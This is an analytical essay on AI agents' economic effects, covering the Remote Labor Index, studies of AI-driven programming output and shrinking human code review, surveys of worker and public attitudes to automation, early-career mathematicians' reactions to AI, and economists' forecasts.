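AI agents can now do a substantial share of the projects that clients used to send to freelancers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them real jobs that professionals had already completed, in areas such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Each project included the client's instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

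Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In results from November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a success rate of 41.3% for that model and about 18% to 21% for the other models in the comparison.

Even at a success rate of 41.3%, most attempts fail, and somebody has to find out which. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an agent's attempt costs $10 and checking it costs the client $30. If the attempt fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer.

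| Agent's success rate | Average cost of trying the agent first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $235 |
| 20% | $200 |
| 41.3% | $157 |

With these invented costs, progress from 2.5% to 20% would give the client no reason to change anything. Beyond that point, the client saves money by trying the agent first, and freelancers start losing work. Agents can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on employment, and then have a large effect quite suddenly. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work. A client who can't read French may not notice a poor French translation until a customer complains.

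The index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes work that doesn't suit this kind of test, namely projects that require physical labour or conversation with other people, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The excluded work may be harder to automate, so 41.3% is not the share of all freelance work that an agent could take over, let alone the share of jobs.

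Businesses' use of AI has grown much more slowly than AI's capabilities. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. A firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs agents all day, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does.

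Evidence of financial benefit is weaker still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. Some companies may have saved time without increasing sales or lowering costs. Competition can also pass the benefit on to customers. If every accounting firm halves the time it spends on a tax return and cuts its price to match, clients pay less and the firms' profits don't change.

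### More code, less human review

Programming is the best field for studying the effects of heavy AI use, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

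The company reached the target in the tenth month. The active developers among the 802 in the study submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers could attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase was shared by all developers, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from better AI.

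Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the heaviest users eventually roughly tripled theirs, while light users gained nothing. The increase was about 44% in newer code and only 12% in older code, where it could have been due to chance. A typical firm may gain less, because many businesses depend on old software and this firm gave its developers unlimited AI budgets.

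Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers eventually reviewed 84% of pull requests. By these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

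Each reviewer's load doubled, which gives some support to economists who expect human checking to stay scarce and valuable. But the company accepted less human checking rather than wait for reviewers or hire enough new ones, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Either much of the earlier review had added little, or the harm will take longer to appear. He and colleagues had no data on security faults or service failures, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when somebody needs to change it.

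People review a smaller share of AI-written code elsewhere too, though the pattern is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Outside reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The difference disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it.

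The second programming study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The combined estimates of the effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at each step towards a finished product.

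| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 30% |

To test whether developers simply adopt new tools at the start of busy periods, the researchers looked at people who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. These developers also became more active, but the increase soon disappeared, whereas the gains from AI lasted at least 30 weeks.

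Demirer and colleagues think that people limit output at the later stages, where they still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at each stage as an elasticity of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. But this limit can change. Autocomplete only helped to write code, while newer agents also prepare pull requests, and the company in the first study had already automated much of its reviewing.

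The number of releases may also understate the gain. Commits grew to 2.8 times their earlier number and releases to 1.3 times, so the average release contains about twice as many commits as before. If those commits improve the product, users benefit even though releases have grown slowly.

Data on apps give little sign of such a benefit so far. The number of new apps has risen across several large online marketplaces since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a larger share of apps attract almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. People also have limited attention, and somebody with a good calendar app doesn't need five more. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, where a small tool may be worth having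 even if only ten people use it.

The two studies have different implications for programmers' jobs. In the app marketplaces, cheaper production hasn't yet created the kind of extra demand that kept cotton weavers employed after the power loom. At the company, total pull requests grew faster than pull requests per person, which implies that the number of people submitting code rose by about half. Some of the increase came from managers returning to programming rather than from new hires. Still, output per person doubled without any sign that the company needed fewer people to write code.

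Experience may affect who benefits from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code, but only experienced ones became measurably more productive. This fits the ADP results, in which outcomes worsened for young workers but not for older ones, though AI tools have improved greatly since 2024.

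### Why neither small effects nor rising ability settles the question

The small effects on employment found so far are weak evidence about the effects of later systems, partly because the data are old. The Danish records end ten months before the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The ADP records end in June 2026, five months before an agent scored 41.3%. No employment study has yet measured what firms do with an agent that can complete two in five of the index's projects.

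Firms also take time to respond. The software company needed ten months to double its output, even though it gave its staff every encouragement. Most businesses haven't started using AI. An employer who expects to need fewer people may wait for some to leave before changing anything. The freelancer example also shows that a machine can improve a great deal before customers have a reason to switch. Bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after cash machines arrived, before mobile banking reduced the need for branches.

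The rising ability of AI agents is weak evidence that large job losses are about to happen. A project in the index comes with clear instructions and all the files it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and persuade colleagues to accept the result. If an agent takes on half of an employee's tasks, the employer may cut the job or give that person other work, which is how most of the Danish users said they had used their saved time. The effect on jobs also depends on demand. If a design studio's staff become twice as productive, it needs the same number of people if it can sell twice as many designs, but only half as many if its sales stay the same.

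### Data that could tell replacement from slow adoption

National employment figures can look much the same whether AI replaces few workers or most firms have barely begun to use it. Figures from the firms that use it most heavily would help tell these two cases apart.

| Explanation | Exposed jobs nationally | Exposed jobs at the heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers, and many firms use it heavily | Fall | Fall |
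| AI replaces workers, but few firms use it heavily | Little change | Fall |
| AI mostly helps workers produce more | Steady or rising | Steady or rising |

The Danish results look most like the last row, but they may come from use that was too light to have a measurable effect. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained their staff, only 28% of workers used one daily. A better test would need logs of how much each firm uses AI, and whether the AI completes whole tasks or only helps with them. Researchers would have to link these logs to monthly payroll records that include each worker's age, occupation and starting date. They would also need each firm's spending on freelancers and agencies, because replacing a translation agency with AI doesn't change a company's own payroll.

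Sales and prices would show whether demand is growing. If a firm's output rises while its jobs exposed to AI fall, AI is probably doing work that people used to do. If both rise, cheaper production may be bringing in enough customers to keep people employed.

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a large employer gives AI agents to some offices at once and to others a year later, choosing the offices at random. Random choice would address the problem that ambitious firms both adopt AI early and hire more people. The experiment would still miss jobs lost at competitors, so researchers would also have to follow whole industries or regions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues want frequent records of every worker in the country, including age and occupation. Such records could show whether the gap among young Americans is national, but not whether AI caused it.

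Some companies already have most of the data the test requires. The one that He and colleagues studied had monthly logs of each developer's AI use, a record of every change to its code, and the job titles of most current staff. If a few hundred companies added data on hiring, pay and sales to records like these, economists could see whether the heaviest users of AI were hiring fewer beginners or needed fewer people to do the same work.

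## Surveys of workers, the public and experts

Company records can show whether firms use AI to do people's work, but not whether the workers or their customers wanted that. Surveys suggest that many American workers would like to hand over part of their jobs to AI. They also suggest that much of the public's resistance to automation would fade if machines were better and cheaper, except for a small group of jobs.

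### What workers would hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated computer-based tasks from their own jobs, 844 tasks in all. For each task, they first considered whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job. Then they imagined an AI system that could do the task completely, and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

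The average answer was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks. Few tasks drew strong feelings, with 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. Workers' most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the responses of 3 or higher, was that it would free time for more valuable work, though this depends on their employer having such work for them.

People in arts, design and media were the least willing to hand over tasks. Only 17.1% of their tasks averaged above 3, and one participant wanted help with tedious steps but "No content creation". Across all occupations, workers were less keen to hand over tasks if they enjoyed them or thought that losing them might put their jobs at risk. Both links were weak. The fear of job loss that workers reported had a correlation of −0.22 with their willingness, which accounts for only about 5% of the differences between tasks. Shao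 and colleagues accept, however, that some workers may have held back in their answers because they worried about job security or surveillance.

The researchers recruited raters through two online work platforms and LinkedIn. Most tasks had few raters, no more than about eight on average, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the score for any one task.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners what current systems could do. These experts were only slightly more likely to judge a task feasible if workers wanted to hand it over. Both groups then rated how much human involvement each task needed, from none to essential. They agreed on 26.9% of tasks, and workers gave the higher rating for 47.5%.

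The paper treats the workers' ratings as the involvement they *desire*, but they were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A bookkeeper could answer "considerable" and still wish AI could do the task alone. The gap is better read as a disagreement about what AI can do than as a demand to stay involved.

Estimates of what AI can do go out of date quickly. The experts rated human involvement as essential for most tasks in only two occupations, aerospace engineer and mathematician. Less than two years later, Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians do more than prove theorems, but few experts would now rank them so high for the same reasons.

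### Objections of performance and of principle

People may oppose automating a job because the machine isn't accurate, reliable or cheap enough. Better machines should remove this performance objection. People may also object on principle, believing that using a machine for the job is wrong however well it does it. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) draws a similar line between cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs likely outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats some actions as valuable or wrong in themselves.

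When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed some fear or dislike. Of these, 45% distrusted the systems' accuracy or abilities, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% thought AI lacked human qualities. So about 13% of all participants raised concerns about performance, and about 5% raised the lack of human qualities, which is closer to an objection of principle. More may have shared these views without mentioning them.

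In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each occupation in their sample twice, first for AI at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Support for AI as an aid to human workers was 94–96%, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*.

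Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is inherently wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They concluded that 12% of occupations were off-limits for this reason. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces some of the scores:

| Occupation | Score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
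| Administrative law judges | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The reasons for the high scores probably differ. A machine that outran every sprinter would defeat the purpose of the race. With judges, people may care about who has the authority to decide, and with childcare they may think a child needs affection that a machine can't give. This view of childcare is partly a belief about what machines can do, so it might weaken if children thrived in a machine's care.

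Friis and Riley's totals also leave about 30% of occupations unexplained. They find that the public supports automating 58% of occupations when AI is better and cheaper, and opposes automating another 12% on principle. In the rest, people neither support automation nor find it especially repugnant. Some participants may not have believed in the imagined AI. Others may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, an objection that wouldn't weaken as AI improved. The percentages also count occupations, not workers, so they don't show what share of jobs public opinion might protect.

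People who object to AI on principle do seem to use it less. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues in which scoring one standard deviation higher on seeing AI in moral terms predicted 42% less use, sometimes more than a year later. The post concludes that people who keep finding new reasons to oppose AI are feeling rather than thinking. But an objection that doesn't depend on consequences can still be carefully considered, as most people's objection to selling votes is.

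Surveys like Friis and Riley's, however, are better evidence of what people would vote for than of what they would buy. Avoiding a chatbot costs little, but paying for a human is often expensive. A father who says in a survey that machines shouldn't look after children might still use one if a nursery cost ten times as much. Customers in the computer-game experiment weren't willing to pay extra for a human designer.

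*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a registered experiment that could narrow this gap. About 1,500 American adults consider uses such as AI judges and autonomous weapons, with or without human oversight, and state the smallest improvement over people that would make them accept the machine. Someone who would accept an AI judge that made 20% fewer errors is objecting to its performance, even if they describe the objection in moral terms. The experiment also includes a donation task with real money.

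### When an objection becomes a rule

Customers' objections protect a job only while those customers are willing to pay for a human, but a law protects it whatever they prefer. Korinek and Suh suggested priests and judges as jobs a society might reserve for people, and both appear near the top of Friis and Riley's list. Churches can decide whom to ordain, and a legislature can require judges to be human. Therapists and doctors need licences, which give their professions a way to exclude machines.

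Illinois has already passed such a law for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bans the use of AI to provide therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The state's regulator said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of qualified professionals. The concern for patients could disappear if trials showed that AI therapists did as well as human ones, but the concern for jobs would remain, and the law might too, since therapists would have a strong reason to defend it.

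Other rules require only that a person take part. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* reports a 2025 survey that asked people about AI that made hiring decisions "without human review" and AI that gave medical advice without a health professional's input. The European right addresses some of the objections people raised. But an employee who approves 300 automated rejections a day may satisfy the rule without judging any of them.

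These protections would not benefit all workers equally. Friis and Riley found that occupations in which the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Someone in a low-paid job that the public is willing to see automated would get no protection, and might pay more for a lawyer or therapist whose job was protected.

### What young mathematicians want from their work

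Mathematicians have more direct experience than most people of machines producing the results. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, conducted between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives figures from the survey's charts: 9% had become more likely to stay, 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI and 10% felt more motivated. Among those who used AI for research, 55% disliked doing so and 31% liked it.

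One question asked whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", which means giving talks, writing survey articles and otherwise helping the community understand a proof that machines have already checked. Many senior mathematicians have proposed this future. More than half of respondents would rather leave, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. But according to the same report, deep understanding and the creation or appreciation of beauty came ahead of solving problems when respondents chose their favourite aspects of mathematics.

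These answers are compatible because the question defined digestion mostly as explaining mathematics to others, and a person can love understanding a subject without wanting to write textbooks about it. Some respondents also doubted that reading a proof could give them the understanding they wanted. One said that even after following every detail of an AI-generated proof, it was hard to feel that the insight was really theirs. Another was relaxed about AI, saying, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Both value understanding for its own sake, but only the first thinks that understanding depends on making the discovery.

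The first respondent may be partly right about learning, since the trial with programmers suggested that struggling with a problem can produce understanding that reading an answer doesn't. But students could gain that understanding by working on problems that machines have already solved.

Others expected funding for human work to run out. One respondent imagined a university choosing between a postdoctoral researcher for 40,000 a year and 2,000 worth of AI use for a professor, and did not trust administrators to choose the researcher. Another found it hard to imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale. A third thought that even an AI able to answer any mathematical question would reduce human understanding in the long run, because fewer people would be paid to study mathematics.

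Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. Almost all the responses came before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, and all came before the Riemann proof. Respondents were also reporting a change in their plans during a frightening few months, and universities won't know how many of them will leave until they take other jobs.

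*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) surveyed people who write formal proofs. Respondents used AI despite complaints about its reliability. Some distinguished between steering the AI and keeping a creative role. The difference matters because a better system may still let people choose the theorem while taking over the parts of the proof work they enjoyed.

### What economists expect

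Economists' forecasts are much calmer than the young mathematicians' answers. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to an exceptionally rapid scenario.

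In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the economists' median forecasts for the United States if it happens:

| Measure | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

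Together, the first two rows imply that the share of adults with jobs would fall from about 60% to 52%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Much of the rest reflects an ageing population. None of these measures shows what workers would earn.

Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. In HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, the middle 80% of forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress run from 45.5% to 61.0%. The top of that range is close to today's rate, while the bottom would mean that about 17 more people in every hundred had left the workforce. The median forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by only about 4 points, at 59.2% and 55.0%. Economists would therefore disagree about AI's effect on work even if they knew how fast it would improve.

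The growth forecast of 3.5% is also far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's models of AGI. Economists may expect a few slow human tasks to hold back the rest of the economy, as in the weak-links models, or expect firms to take decades to reorganise. They may also have struggled to work through the consequences of a scenario they considered unlikely, as members of the public may have when Friis and Riley asked them to imagine a better and cheaper AI.

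The scenario may seem more likely now because AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since the survey began. An economist might therefore raise the 14% without changing any of the forecasts in the table.

The economists also ranked 43 groups of occupations by how much they expected employment to grow by 2030. General clerks and customer service clerks were among the groups at the bottom, where most economists expected employment to fall. File clerks had the lowest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's published list, so public opinion is unlikely to protect the clerical jobs that economists think are most at risk. Of six policies in the survey, the economists most favoured support for retraining. Retraining would help a clerk only if the new job lasted long enough to justify the time spent learning it.
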